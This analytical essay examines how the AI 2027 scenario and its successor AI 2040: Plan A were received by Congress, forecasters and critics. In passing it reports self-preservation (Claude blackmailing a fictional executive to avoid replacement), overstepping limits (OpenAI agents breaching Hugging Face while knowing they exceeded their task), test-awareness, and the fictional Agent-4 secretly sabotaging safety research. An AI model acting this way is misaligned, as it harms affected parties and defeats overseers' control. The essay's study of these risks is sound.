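Several ideas from AI 2027 still came up. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said he understood that AI systems would soon do their own research and development. Mark Beall, who had helped launch the Pentagon's AI centre and now works for the AI Policy Network, answered that a system that could build its own successors was the "very clear red line" where the danger starts. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether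 China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, a scenario closer to the plot of AI 2027 than anything Vance said.

All of these ideas could have reached the committee from other sources. Anthropic had published experiments in which its model Claude tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced, and Clark told Moran that nobody would want such a system to design its own successor. Beall cited a "San Francisco consensus" that very advanced AI might arrive before anyone was ready. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* to show his colleagues AI that had escaped human control.

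Beall also tried to separate the race between America and China for commercial and military advantage from the race towards superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time. He wanted America to win the first and, if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, to open a narrow dialogue with China about the second. Not everyone kept the two apart. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted America to pursue AI with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, because the first country to reach superintelligence would probably set the rules for everyone else. Moran agreed with Beall's red line and concluded a moment later that "we have to win this race".

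Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter account of the hearing, said it showed a level of awareness that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.) The newsletter does not credit AI 2027 and compares the hearing with recent essays by the Democratic politicians Pete Buttigieg and Chris Murphy. The timing is equally consistent with some influence from the scenario, from Anthropic's experiments, or from DeepSeek, the Chinese model that members repeatedly mentioned.

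### Kokotajlo's testimony of September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the subject on 30 September, and Kokotajlo was one of the witnesses. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), the published text of his five-minute talk, mentions neither AI 2027 nor China.

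Kokotajlo still made much of the scenario's technical argument to the senators. He told them that AI already writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these companies are starting to train systems to do the rest of the research. If they succeed, he said, people will be like the board of directors of a company otherwise made up of AIs, and will depend on the AIs to explain what is happening. He also warned that systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and that researchers are losing the ability to follow a system's thinking by reading its written reasoning, as he had predicted.

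| In AI 2027 | In the talk to the Senate |
|---|---|
| One company, OpenBrain, leads its rivals by three to nine months | Anthropic and OpenAI race each other |
| A superhuman AI researcher exists in August 2027 | About a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 |
| OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 | Future swarms are hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face |
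| Agent-4 secretly sabotages safety research | The agents at Hugging Face knew they were exceeding their task and carried on |
| China steals Agent-2, and both countries move forces around Taiwan | No equivalent |

Some of the figures have barely changed. Kokotajlo estimated that the Hugging Face swarm had about a thousand agents, so a swarm hundreds of times larger would have several hundred thousand, roughly the size of OpenBrain's workforce.

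The date has changed more, and Kokotajlo now gives it as a median, the end of 2028. A median implies a 50% chance that the event happens by then, and under the squared-error score a 50% forecast gets 0.25 whether or not it does, so this single forecast can't count much for or against him. But a senator who hears a median is less likely to mistake it for a schedule than a reader who sees "August 2027" at the top of a chapter.

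Kokotajlo first recommended more transparency, saying that METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had only six days on the premises. His second recommendation was to redirect computing power. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of theirs for AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to, for example, 10%. The proposal fits the scenario, in which computing power is the bottleneck in research. He also suggested checking whether the companies had slowed down by seeing whether their progress towards automated research fell visibly below its current trend.

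The senators took up the first recommendation more than the second. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that several of them supported more public reporting of AI incidents, which METR's president, Chris Painter, had also urged. Krishnan does not mention the proposal on computing power. Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, was more interested in making developers pay for the damage their systems cause, and promoted a bill to do so, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Kokotajlo had left China out of his talk, but Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that senators split over whether slowing AI down would give China the lead.

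### Forecasters and laboratory staff

Forecasters and technical critics have argued more about dates, rates and mechanisms than about Taiwan or the White House. In the online debate that produced the first two readings of Vance, the critic and a defender of AI 2027 also went through its technical claims one by one.

They discussed the scenario's dates by comparing its forecasts for mid-2025 with the results. The defender pointed out that systems had reached 60% on OSWorld by early August, against a forecast of 65%, and 75% on SWE-bench Verified in June, against a forecast of 85%. The critic replied that such scores are weak evidence of usefulness, because companies treat benchmarks as targets.

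Their argument about rates arose because the critic misread the claim that OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is 50% faster. The critic took this to mean faster than its competitors and based several objections on that reading. The defender pointed to the definition of the progress multiplier in an expandable box. The critic conceded the mistake and admitted missing the definition despite reading the piece fairly closely. A casual reader has little chance of finding a definition that a hostile reader missed while looking for errors.

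The defender and the critic did not agree on how superhuman coders would speed up research. Following the takeoff supplement, the defender argued that they would let researchers try many more designs, keep track of the results, and stop bad experiments early instead of leaving them to run overnight. The critic answered that one line of ordinary code can stop a failed experiment, and that researchers can already queue as many as they like. The defender accepted that computing power would limit the gain. If 300,000 AI researchers shared the computers that had served 5,000 people, each would have a sixtieth as much computing power. Kokotajlo's statement that AI now writes almost all the code at the leading companies suggests that the scenario was broadly right about coding, but it does not establish how much faster research goes as a result, which is what the critic doubted.

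Kokotajlo disagrees more fundamentally with Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who regards AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly through the economy. The two debated in Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025). They would still disagree if the forecast for the superhuman coder moved from 2027 to 2031, because Narayanan doubts that the scenario's later steps follow from it.

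Evidence about how laboratory staff reacted to AI 2027 comes mostly from Kokotajlo. In its introduction to an interview with him, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours says researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tell him the scenario seems less wild to them than to the public, because many of them expect something similar. It also says that people who protect AI models assume a determined intruder could steal them, which would support the scenario's premise about theft. These are second-hand reports of private conversations, and people who agree with Kokotajlo may be more willing to talk to him. If many researchers already expected something similar, the scenario may not have changed their minds about much. Lifland made a more modest claim to AXRP, that a scenario helps people who already agree with it decide what to work on first.

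### Readers and viewers

According to the same introduction from 80,000 Hours, over a million people read AI 2027 in the first few weeks, including Vance. The introduction does not explain how readers were counted, or whether the figure includes people who only opened the website. Lifland said only that lots of people had read it. He credited the format, saying that a scenario feels more pressing or real than an abstract argument and is easier to finish.

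80,000 Hours also turned AI 2027 into a video. The presenter, Aric Floyd, opens with the scenario's claim that superhuman AI will matter more over the next decade than the industrial revolution did. He then introduces Kokotajlo as someone known for being "very early and very right" about AI. He lists predictions Kokotajlo made in 2021 that came true, such as the rise of chatbots and American controls on chip exports, but omits the predicted wave of AI propaganda, which never came.

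Floyd shows a clip of Vice President Vance as evidence that people in power are paying attention. In it, Vance says he is worried about "this stuff" and has read AI 2027. In the full interview, "this stuff" meant hacked bank accounts and failing communications, but viewers of the clip could easily think he was worried about the events in the scenario. Most of them cannot check a forecast about automated research, so they are likely to give such an endorsement a lot of weight.

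People who met the material through podcasts and videos heard about different parts of it. The 80,000 Hours interview opens with Kokotajlo's warning that if a handful of companies each run a few AI systems, copied a million times, about ten minds will decide almost everything. He is worried there about power more than about timing or China. The Bankless episode reached an audience that mainly follows cryptocurrency, and its host told listeners that the debate with Narayanan had perhaps been keeping him up at night. His remark is some evidence that the subject affected him, but it doesn't show which side he believed.

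### Does the story feed the race?

Gary Marcus, whom the AI Futures Project lists among its reviewers, has argued that stories like AI 2027 speed up the race they warn about. He says they help AI companies raise money by making superhuman AI sound imminent, and encourage Washington to believe that a lead of a few months over China would be decisive. The critic in the online debate made a similar charge about the slowdown ending, saying that the transfer of rivals' computing power to OpenBrain read like a business plan for OpenAI.

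In a footnote, AI 2027 denies mixing prediction with recommendation in the hope of making the prediction come true, and says its authors hope none of it happens. That addresses their motives, but Marcus objected to the scenario's effects. The critic's opponent had a better reply, that the plot gives nobody a reason to want to win the race. A leading Chinese company would build a misaligned system just as OpenBrain does, so whether the first superintelligence is aligned matters more than who builds it. The critic answered that authors who believe this should not have made an arms race with China their main plot.

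The timing of events in Washington counts against Marcus. The United States had already restricted chip exports to China in 2022. When John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee, opened the June 2025 hearing by declaring a new Cold War with AI at its centre, he was repeating a view his committee had held for years. The senators in 2026 asked about China's lead without prompting from Kokotajlo. AI companies also made their own claims about imminent AI, as Clark did before the House committee. A scenario by outsiders may have made those claims more credible, but to show that it sped anything up, Marcus would need to identify an investor or official who acted differently because of it, and Vance's interview does not show that he did.

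Still, the charge is partly right, because AI 2027 can give readers a specific reason to refuse a pause: DeepCent is only two months behind when the Oversight Committee makes its decision. The team's later work avoids this problem better than the footnote does. The talk to the Senate describes a race between two American companies, which Congress can regulate without China's consent, and the July 2026 plan openly calls for delay. The team also defends AI 2027 as a picture of what happens without a plan. In a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, they suggest it to people who expect to "muddle through" as an example of what that might look like.

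### Use, core and traffic

Forecasters made the clearest use of AI 2027. They compared its predictions with results and disputed the model behind its dates, which the AI Futures Project then revised. 80,000 Hours also used the scenario for a video. Laboratory staff may recognise their own expectations in it, but that alone does not count as use. Lifland's claim about priorities would count if someone could name a project that started, stopped or moved because of the scenario. Officials have so far only been readers. Vance mentioned the document once, the House committee did not mention it, and the Senate heard from its lead author but was not told about the story. Some congressional staff played in the exercises before publication, but that is not the same as changing a bill or a contingency plan. Most of the public only read or watched the scenario.

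The groups also remember different things, so the scenario does poorly on the core test. The forecasters disagree about the progress multiplier and the automation of research, Vance's answer was about China, and the senators dealt with agents that had already attacked a company. These topics are connected by the assumption that the first company to automate AI research will not control the result. That assumption was prominent in Kokotajlo's talk but missing from Vance's answer.

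On the traffic test, ideas have moved both ways between forecasters and the authors, because criticism of the timelines model led to new dates. Since publication, ideas have moved almost entirely one way between the authors and officials, from the scenario to the Senate. Kokotajlo turned parts of the story into testimony that suited a hearing on rogue agents, and the senators responded with their own ideas, above all Hawley's on liability. For that exchange to count as traffic, a later scenario would have to include a rule like Hawley's and work out whether a company that expected to pay for the damage would still have kept Agent-4 running.

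## The case that a detailed story helps different experts work together

Some months before Hawley promoted his liability bill in the Senate, the AI Futures Project asked what such a law would do in the world of AI 2027. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a blog post from while the team was drafting its next scenario, challenges anyone with a plan for advanced AI to write a plausible story in which the plan makes things better. The team calls this scenario scrutiny. Unlike scenario planning, which explores many possible futures, it tests one proposal. The team considers it a bad sign for a plan if its proposer cannot write such a story. A plan that passes has met only a minimum standard, so it merits consideration but not yet adoption.

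The argument for detailed stories is that writing one requires combining the knowledge of specialists who normally work on separate parts of a problem. A machine-learning researcher can recommend a pause in AI development without explaining how one government would check on another, and a diplomat can recommend a treaty without knowing how many chips a country could hide. Someone writing a story about the pause needs both answers to describe what happens in the following month.

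Kokotajlo's favourite example, from the jasmi.news interview *forecasts vs. fiction*, is an exercise the team ran while writing AI 2027. The players asked their superhuman AI researchers to build a lie detector that worked. Treaty negotiators could then question both countries' leaders every day about cheating, so agreements that had looked hopeless became credible. But the American president also used the device to test the loyalty of his own people, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says the team hadn't been thinking about lie detectors until then. The steps from the invention to the coup involved technology, diplomacy and domestic politics, and few specialists would have followed them all the way.

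Kokotajlo also defends scenario writing as a way to find out where people disagree. If two people each write even a page with dates on it, they can compare the pages and may find that they agree for three years, after which one expects an intelligence explosion and the other a gradual change in the economy. At one of the team's workshops, participants wrote for three hours and then taped their scenarios to a wall, ordered from fast to slow. Critics can accept AI 2027 up to the step they reject and write their own continuation from there, which is much less work than writing a whole scenario. Kokotajlo would most like to see this from optimists at AI companies, who he thinks rarely explain how they will make their AI safe or who will control it.

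In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND (2026) similarly advise government officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as exact dates to plan around. They note that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions, and that decision-makers need to know whether such people differ over facts, models or values. Language models wrote most of the RAND report's draft, under human direction and review, and Kokotajlo was one of the people who commented on it. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* (2026) describes a workshop that put the same idea into practice by asking unions, companies and civil society groups to imagine themselves in two versions of 2030 and work backwards to what they should start doing in 2026. Neither source measures whether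 people cooperate better with a story in front of them than with an ordinary policy paper.

### What scrutiny should expose

The AI Futures Project lists six kinds of weakness that it expects scrutiny to reveal in proposals. One is an empty appeal to shared values. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational development" of AI may find, when trying to write the scene, that they have nothing in mind beyond approval of democracy. Another is a bad analogy. Governments have often responded to automation with retraining, which made sense when machines left other work for people to do. If AI can also do the new jobs, the author has to explain what work the retraining would prepare people for.

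Many strategies have consequences that nobody has examined. The post's example is the aim of beating China to AGI, about which the pseudonymous writer Gwern has asked what happens next. Suppose America wins and China needs a year to catch up. America could use that year to sabotage Chinese laboratories, sell China a licence, or enjoy the economic growth while its lead runs out. People who agree on beating China may be horrified by each other's choice among these policies.

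Plans also go wrong when they include actors who ignore their incentives, such as countries that sign a treaty and then stop looking for ways around it. The team suggests asking whether the world in the story is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. A reader objected in a comment on the post that governments are not that rational, citing Trump's tariffs. The team had partly addressed this in a footnote, where they accept that people act against their interests but ask the story's author to explain why.

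The other two weaknesses are inconsistency, where parts of a plan do not fit together, and missing the main problem, which the team illustrates with liability.

### A liability law meets Agent-4

Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm its product causes, even if the developer wasn't careless. Suppose Congress passes such a law in 2026 and events then follow AI 2027 until OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent close behind. The AI Futures Project grants that the law may have prevented some risky product launches before that point, but cannot see how it would settle this decision.

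The economics of liability suggest why. Liability deters a company through the damages it expects to pay. OpenBrain may owe little if it keeps control of Agent-4, but if it loses control as badly as in the race ending, no court will be left to award damages. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore weakest against the outcome the authors fear most.

They concede that this result depends on the story. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI can write a different one, in which the courts are still there to make the developer pay. They also accept that a law can be worth passing as part of a larger package, even if it would not change how the story ends. For such a marginal policy they propose a gentler test, in which the author looks for a scenario where the policy does matter, then asks how likely that scenario is and how much he had to change his original expectations to reach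 it.

Liability does fairly well when tested against the Hugging Face break-in, which had an identifiable victim, a developer with plenty of money, and working courts. A developer that expected to pay for such a break-in would have had a reason to spend more on containing its agents. A lawyer who favours Hawley's approach and a researcher who finds it irrelevant may agree about the law but be picturing different accidents. Two short stories would show this faster than more argument about tort law.

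### The missing verification technology

While writing their scenario, the team found an inconsistency in it. They wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify what each side's datacentres were doing, and much of this technology did not exist. So they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American crash programme for Covid vaccines. This also changed which policies they wanted governments to pursue first.

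This is the best example in favour of the method because the gain is easy to identify. An agreement needs hardware that takes time to develop, so somebody has to fund that hardware before the politicians are ready to negotiate. A list of good policies could have included both the agreement and the hardware without showing that the hardware had to come first.

Kokotajlo has since said that the technology lowers the cost of an agreement but is not strictly necessary. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, he pointed out that inspectors could visit every large datacentre today and check by touch that the chips were cold. But chips that are switched off cannot serve customers. With monitoring devices, and kits that prevent existing datacentres from training new models, most of that business could continue. He estimated that the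 initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars, and that monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new datacentre.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's finished scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, appeared in July 2026. Tremlett's discussion thread *AI 2040* (2026) lists six authors: Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo from the AI 2027 team, plus Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. The scenario is a recommendation, though its authors think it plausible enough to aim for. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander explains that the authors assume America makes wise choices, while every other country follows its own interests and tries to thwart America when that serves them.

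Superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in this world if nobody intervened. AI dominates the presidential election of 2028, and the winner has five options:

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races ahead without slowing down |
| C | Slows down by a few months, as far as its lead over China allows |
| B | Slows down a little and also holds China back, by means that range from export controls to sabotage |
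| A | Agrees with China on a slowdown that each can verify |
| S | Agrees with China to shut AI development down |

Under Plan A, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones and put them in datacentres that the other side can inspect. All training of new models pauses for about six months in 2029. It then resumes in datacentres that publish everything they do, so that foreign governments and independent scientists can see how each model is made. Customers' conversations with chatbots stay private. By the middle of the 2030s, AI matches top human experts, and the governments pause again until researchers have solved alignment. Superintelligence follows in 2040. Despite the "slowdown", the economy doubles roughly every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans are still in paid work. The rest live on a citizens' dividend.

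Several parts of the plan show how an estimate from one field can determine a decision in another. By the plan's estimate, the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Anyone who secretly trained a dangerous system on the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so alignment researchers have about that long to finish their work. Alexander notes that the American–Russian arms control treaties lasted a few decades and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years, which suggests a similar deadline.

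Another problem is that the world keeps building chips during the slowdown. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his rough guess was that ten times more computing power makes AI research about three times faster, and a hundred times more makes it ten times faster. If the step from automated research to superintelligence would have taken a year when the agreement began, it would take about five weeks after a hundredfold increase in computing power. If the agreement broke down at that point, the situation would be more dangerous than if nobody had signed it.

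The authors therefore want both governments to be able to destroy the new datacentres. They propose kill switches and, in case those fail, suggest America build its datacentres in Mongolia and China build its in Canada, where each could easily seize the other's. An engineer who thinks the square-root guess is wrong has a reason to question where the buildings go, and a general who finds the locations absurd has to say what else should stop the race from restarting.

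More than a dozen supplements contain the estimates behind the story. The Covert Project supplement explains how many chips a government could hide, the Verification supplement describes monitoring devices that would take a year or two to prepare, and another models the speed of AI progress. Separating the estimates from the story seems to work for technical readers. In the discussion *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of them asked what would happen if a secret project discovered a brain-like design that needed few chips. The reply cited the supplement on AI progress and argued that such sudden leaps seem to be rare. This turned a disagreement about the plot into one about how often such leaps happen, which somebody could try to measure.

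### How policy specialists received it

Kevin Frazier, who directs a University of Texas programme on AI and law and interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare, was enthusiastic about the method, though careful not to endorse a pause. He complained that people usually publish a policy idea and expect officials to do the rest, and said he would assign AI 2040 to his students and have them put their own ideas through scenario scrutiny. If he does, the scenario will pass the use test with at least one group outside forecasting. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* was also sympathetic. It described Plan A as an old and simple idea, arms control, which the team had tried to work out how to implement.

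Critics could say quite precisely what they thought would fail. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, argues in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that unused software accumulates along with the chips. Under Plan A, companies must publish new algorithms and regulators decide which are too dangerous to use, so a country that broke the agreement could adopt all the forbidden ones almost at once. Kill switches would not help much, since they destroy hardware and everyone would already have read the algorithms.

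Dave Friedman's objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* is about statecraft. He argues that China would agree because it would get access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and he expects Washington to reject the agreement for the same reasons. If America kept a decisive lead instead, he thinks Beijing would see the arrangement as containment. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes what happens after the signing. Transparency shows each side what the other is training, but bargaining power decides what gets banned, so the critic thinks the arrangement would let the two sides make well-informed threats and would include little that deserves to be called a deal. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He expects a lot of yelling at first and hopes for something more orderly later.

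Friedman has found the weakest step, and the team's own question about incentives leads to it. The team worked hard to show why China would agree, but assumed from the start that America would. That assumption is legitimate in a recommendation to the American government, but it leaves open whether any president could get such an agreement past his own party. Better monitoring devices will not answer that question. The team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening.

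The scenario's reception also changed Kokotajlo's mind on an important point. In the scenario, little happens until the agreement with China. He told 80,000 Hours that, after hearing from a variety of people, he wished the team had shown America regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to do the same. He now considers that sequence more plausible and a better strategy, and his talk to the Senate two months later is consistent with it. This looks like the exchange between forecasters and policymakers that was missing after AI 2027, although he did not say whether any of the people who persuaded him work in government.

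Not every critic took up the invitation to name a step they disagreed with. Semafor's writer liked the message that safety and economic growth can go together but thought the plot read a bit like a fairy tale. A reader in Tremlett's thread wondered who such scenarios are for, since politicians do not seem to care. Most of the detailed criticism came from people who already write about advanced AI, professionally or as a hobby. The scenario has helped them argue with each other, which has some value, but they already shared much of their vocabulary.

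### The costs the authors admit

The AI Futures Project acknowledges four drawbacks of the method and suggests a remedy for each. One drawback is that a story does not show which parts its authors are sure of, or which details its conclusions depend on. Stating probabilities in the story itself would make it awkward to read, for example if the government nationalised AI "with 38% probability" and then did something else. The team instead suggests footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements. These help readers who open them, but the argument over the progress multiplier showed that even a fairly careful critic may not do so.

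Plan A makes this harder, because readers also have to separate recommendations from predictions. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, found it difficult to tell them apart, and he said he felt "a bit bad" about that. A supplement called "Plan A assumptions" explains that everything is a prediction except the main recommendations. In the story, for example, foreigners receive a smaller dividend than Americans. Plan A predicts this but does not endorse it, and favors equal payments in the long run. A reader could understandably mistake the unequal dividend for a proposal and attack it, and a label in the text would have prevented this better than a supplement.

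Length is another drawback. AI 2027 runs to about 50 pages, and its successor, Plan A, runs to 90, according to the title of SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*. The AI Futures Project recommends a short list of the main ideas for busy policymakers, and at least one reader, hardlyworking1, wrote his own summary in *Executive summary*. But when the AI Futures Project published Plan A, it also warned that summaries do not do it justice. This follows from its own case for a story, which rests on the links between the steps, because a list leaves those links out. An official who reads only that the plan would "buy time" and "diffuse AI broadly" gets the kind of abstract proposal that scenario scrutiny was supposed to replace.

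The authors also worry about illusory confidence, since a writer who has worked out a story in detail may feel surer of it while still being confused about the parts they skipped. They mention that people tend to find easily imagined events more likely, an effect psychologists have studied in experiments. They rely on outside reviewers to catch the remaining confusions, and claim that writing a scenario still clears up more confusion than abstract argument, but give no evidence for the comparison. Reviewers can only correct what they know about. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that when the team asked people in Washington who would win the 2028 election, nobody knew, so the team picked Vance as a best guess. The scenario presents this guess in the same way as it would a claim based on years of data.

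The team considers anchoring on a single path perhaps the biggest risk. It recommends policies that would also work in other plausible worlds, and it writes additional scenarios to check whether they would. Plan A comes with short stories about Plans B, C, D and S, and with a branch in which regulators wrongly approve a dangerous system, which the team considers the most likely way for the plan to fail. This improves on the two endings of AI 2027, but all these branches start from a world that is a year or two away from superintelligence. The alternatives in the flowchart mostly vary what governments do about the technology, and one of Alexander's readers at Astral Codex Ten asked for more on what would happen to the plan if AI self-improvement stalled or slowed down. Other authors could write the missing scenarios, and the team has tried to recruit them. Its contest after AI 2027 attracted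 about fifteen entries, most of which Kokotajlo thought were poor.

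## The case that a detailed story hides contested assumptions

The AI Futures Project worries that writers who work out a story in detail may become too sure of it. Some critics worry more about the readers. A reader is likely to ask why anyone thinks AI systems will soon acquire good scientific judgement if a report claims it, but more likely to ask what happens next if a story describes it as something that happened at OpenBrain last month. The critics think that much of AI 2027's persuasive power comes from this shift in attention, which leads readers to accept contested premises without questioning them.

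### Events in place of explanations

Marcus makes this charge in the most detail in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, an essay he wrote before OpenAI released GPT-5. The novelist Ewan Morrison helped him spot the scenario's literary techniques. Marcus likes the aim of shaking people out of their passivity and calls the scenario masterful as an exercise in vividness, but he thinks it relies on narrative technique where it should rely on forecasting.

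Marcus asks how anybody builds the scenario's successive Agents. For Agent-2, he quotes a passage in which datacentres full of copies work "day and night" on synthetic data (training material produced by AI systems), which he thinks amounts to magic. Companies had made real gains with synthetic data in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but nobody knows how to do the same for a question like what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy.

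Marcus chose the wrong passage, because it comes from the March 2027 chapter and describes how Agent-2 turns into Agent-3. The January chapter has more detail on where Agent-2 came from. OpenBrain filters its synthetic data, pays billions of dollars for recordings of people doing long tasks, and trains the system on games, coding and research problems. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project names models from DeepSeek and Meta whose developers had already filtered data in a similar way.

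Marcus's objection is stronger against a passage he doesn't quote. In a box in the March chapter, the AI Futures Project explains "iterated distillation and amplification", one of the two breakthroughs behind Agent-3. Developers let a model think for longer, or run many copies and keep the best answers, which takes more computation but gives better results. They then train a new model to reach the same results with less computation, and repeat the cycle. AlphaGo learned to play Go this way. The AI Futures Project concedes that the method had so far worked on tasks with clear answers, such as mathematics and coding, which is Marcus's point. It then reports that models "have become sufficiently good at verifying more subjective things" for the method to work on many other tasks. The AI Futures Project identifies the obstacle correctly but gives no reason to expect that it will be gone by 2027.

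Marcus is less fair about the other breakthrough, "neuralese recurrence", which he dismisses with "whatever that is" and compares to the positronic brain in *Star Trek*. The box on neuralese explains it quite well. When a language model reasons in text, it passes information back to itself one token, or fragment of a word, at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each one carries about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000). Passing back the model's internal vectors, which contain several thousand numbers, could carry over 1,000 times as much. Researchers at Meta had built a version in 2024. The authors say that, as far as they knew, no leading company had adopted it, because a model that reasons this way can't learn to predict many words at once, which slows training. They forecast that the trade-off will look much better by April 2027, partly because of "better techniques", but don't say what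 these would be.

AI 2027 explains less by the September 2027 section. Agent-3 makes "substantial algorithmic strides" and the result is Agent-4. A long footnote estimates how efficiently Agent-4 learns compared with a human, but AI 2027 never describes the strides. The omission is defensible, because anyone who could describe the algorithms of 2027 could have used them in 2025. Economists also forecast growth without naming the inventions that will cause it, but they can do this because they have a record of past growth. If AI 2027 relies on past trends in the same way, readers should judge those trends, and the scenes inside OpenBrain add no evidence.

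Marcus also objects to the way the story moves from technology to politics. In May 2027, the President and his advisers, who have been shown an early version of Agent-3, agree that AGI is probably imminent. Marcus complains that readers hear about Agent-3 at second hand instead of learning how it works, which isn't quite right, because the boxes about Agent-3 come two chapters earlier. The problem is that the scenario attributes a contested judgement to people who have seen evidence no reader can see. In the same chapter, most academics, politicians and journalists "continue to underestimate the pace of progress", and in July the sceptics are still pointing out what the latest model can't do. The story therefore presents people who share a sceptical reader's views as already wrong. The scenario cites two analyses which suggest that experts underestimated AI progress over the past decade.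 That is a real argument, but it can't establish that sceptics will be wrong in 2027 too.

AI 2027 also changes how it describes AI motives as the story proceeds. In January 2027, when OpenBrain's safety team asks whether Agent-2 could escape, it puts "want" and "survive" in quotation marks. By September, it says without any such hedge that Agent-4 "likes succeeding at tasks". It warns that it risks anthropomorphizing, and an early footnote calls the whole subject of AI drives "terribly controversial and confusing". These warnings are honest, but the plot only works if Agent-4 wants something, so anyone who follows it has to take that wanting literally.

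Marcus's forecasts have held up poorly. He thought it unlikely that reliable agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025, and AI now does almost all the coding at the leading companies, if Kokotajlo's Senate testimony is right. Still, his complaint about missing explanations doesn't depend on those forecasts, or on his attempt to show the story is nearly impossible by multiplying eight invented probabilities.

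### Graphs, citations and a borrowed world

Marcus says that AI 2027 is written like a thriller but "crafted to look like science", with interactive graphs and many citations, and he compares it to Michael Crichton's novels. He points to the claim at the top of the first page that superhuman AI will matter more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. AI 2027 gives no source or measure for this claim. Shortly afterwards it mentions that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all expect AGI within five years, but these people sell AI.

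The design of the website also makes it hard to tell a calculated number from an invented one. For 2026, the AI Futures Project gives OpenBrain $35 billion in revenue and AI a 2.5% share of American power capacity. For July 2027, it gives a poll in which 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure. The poll looks as exact as the power figure, though the team published research on computing power and none on public opinion. The box on superhuman coders also contained a misleading graph of rising AI capability, which the team replaced in December 2025, after eight months, because they had made a mistake in producing it. They wrote that the new graph included "an actual trajectory" from their model, which implies that the old one did not.

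The supporting research does have substance. Marcus calls the appendix on superhuman coding "thoughtful", although he complains that it is hidden. He reads it as showing only that such coders could arrive in 2027, whereas in the story they do. By his count, just one of the three forecasts in its opening graph gives even a 50% chance by then, and all three allow for much later dates. A reader who checks the research will therefore be less confident than one who only notices that it exists.

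Emily (2025), in *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*, goes further than Marcus. Her piece, signed with only her first name, appeared in the newsletter of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast that mocks inflated claims about AI. Writers of fan fiction set their stories in a world that someone else invented, and they can leave out much of the groundwork because their readers already know the world and care about the characters. Emily thinks AI 2027 does the same with a world taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and writers with similar ideas, and that its story is coherent only to readers who already know how that world works. She has nothing against fan fiction, and she regrets having called AI 2027 "bad" fan fiction, since an outsider to the fandom can't judge. She now calls it "dishonest or disguised" because, in her view, its authors present derivative fiction as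 original non-fiction and polished it to influence policymakers.

AI 2027 borrows from older ideas. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces the "intelligence explosion" back to a 1966 paper by I. J. Good, and follows the idea that machines will inevitably surpass people through Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil to Nick Bostrom. An old idea can still be correct, and AI 2027 explains most of its terms to newcomers. But in the scenario, OpenBrain needs only a month to get from a superintelligent AI researcher to general superintelligence, a step that will seem much more natural to people who have read Bostrom. Someone new to these ideas may well wonder why skill in AI research should carry over so quickly to persuasion or military strategy.

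The word "disguised" is harder to defend. The authors state that OpenBrain is fictional, and they call their task "impossible", like predicting how a third world war would go. Emily also suggests that they are too deep in their own fandom to recognise it as one, which would make them mistaken about what they wrote rather than dishonest.

### How the plot removes options

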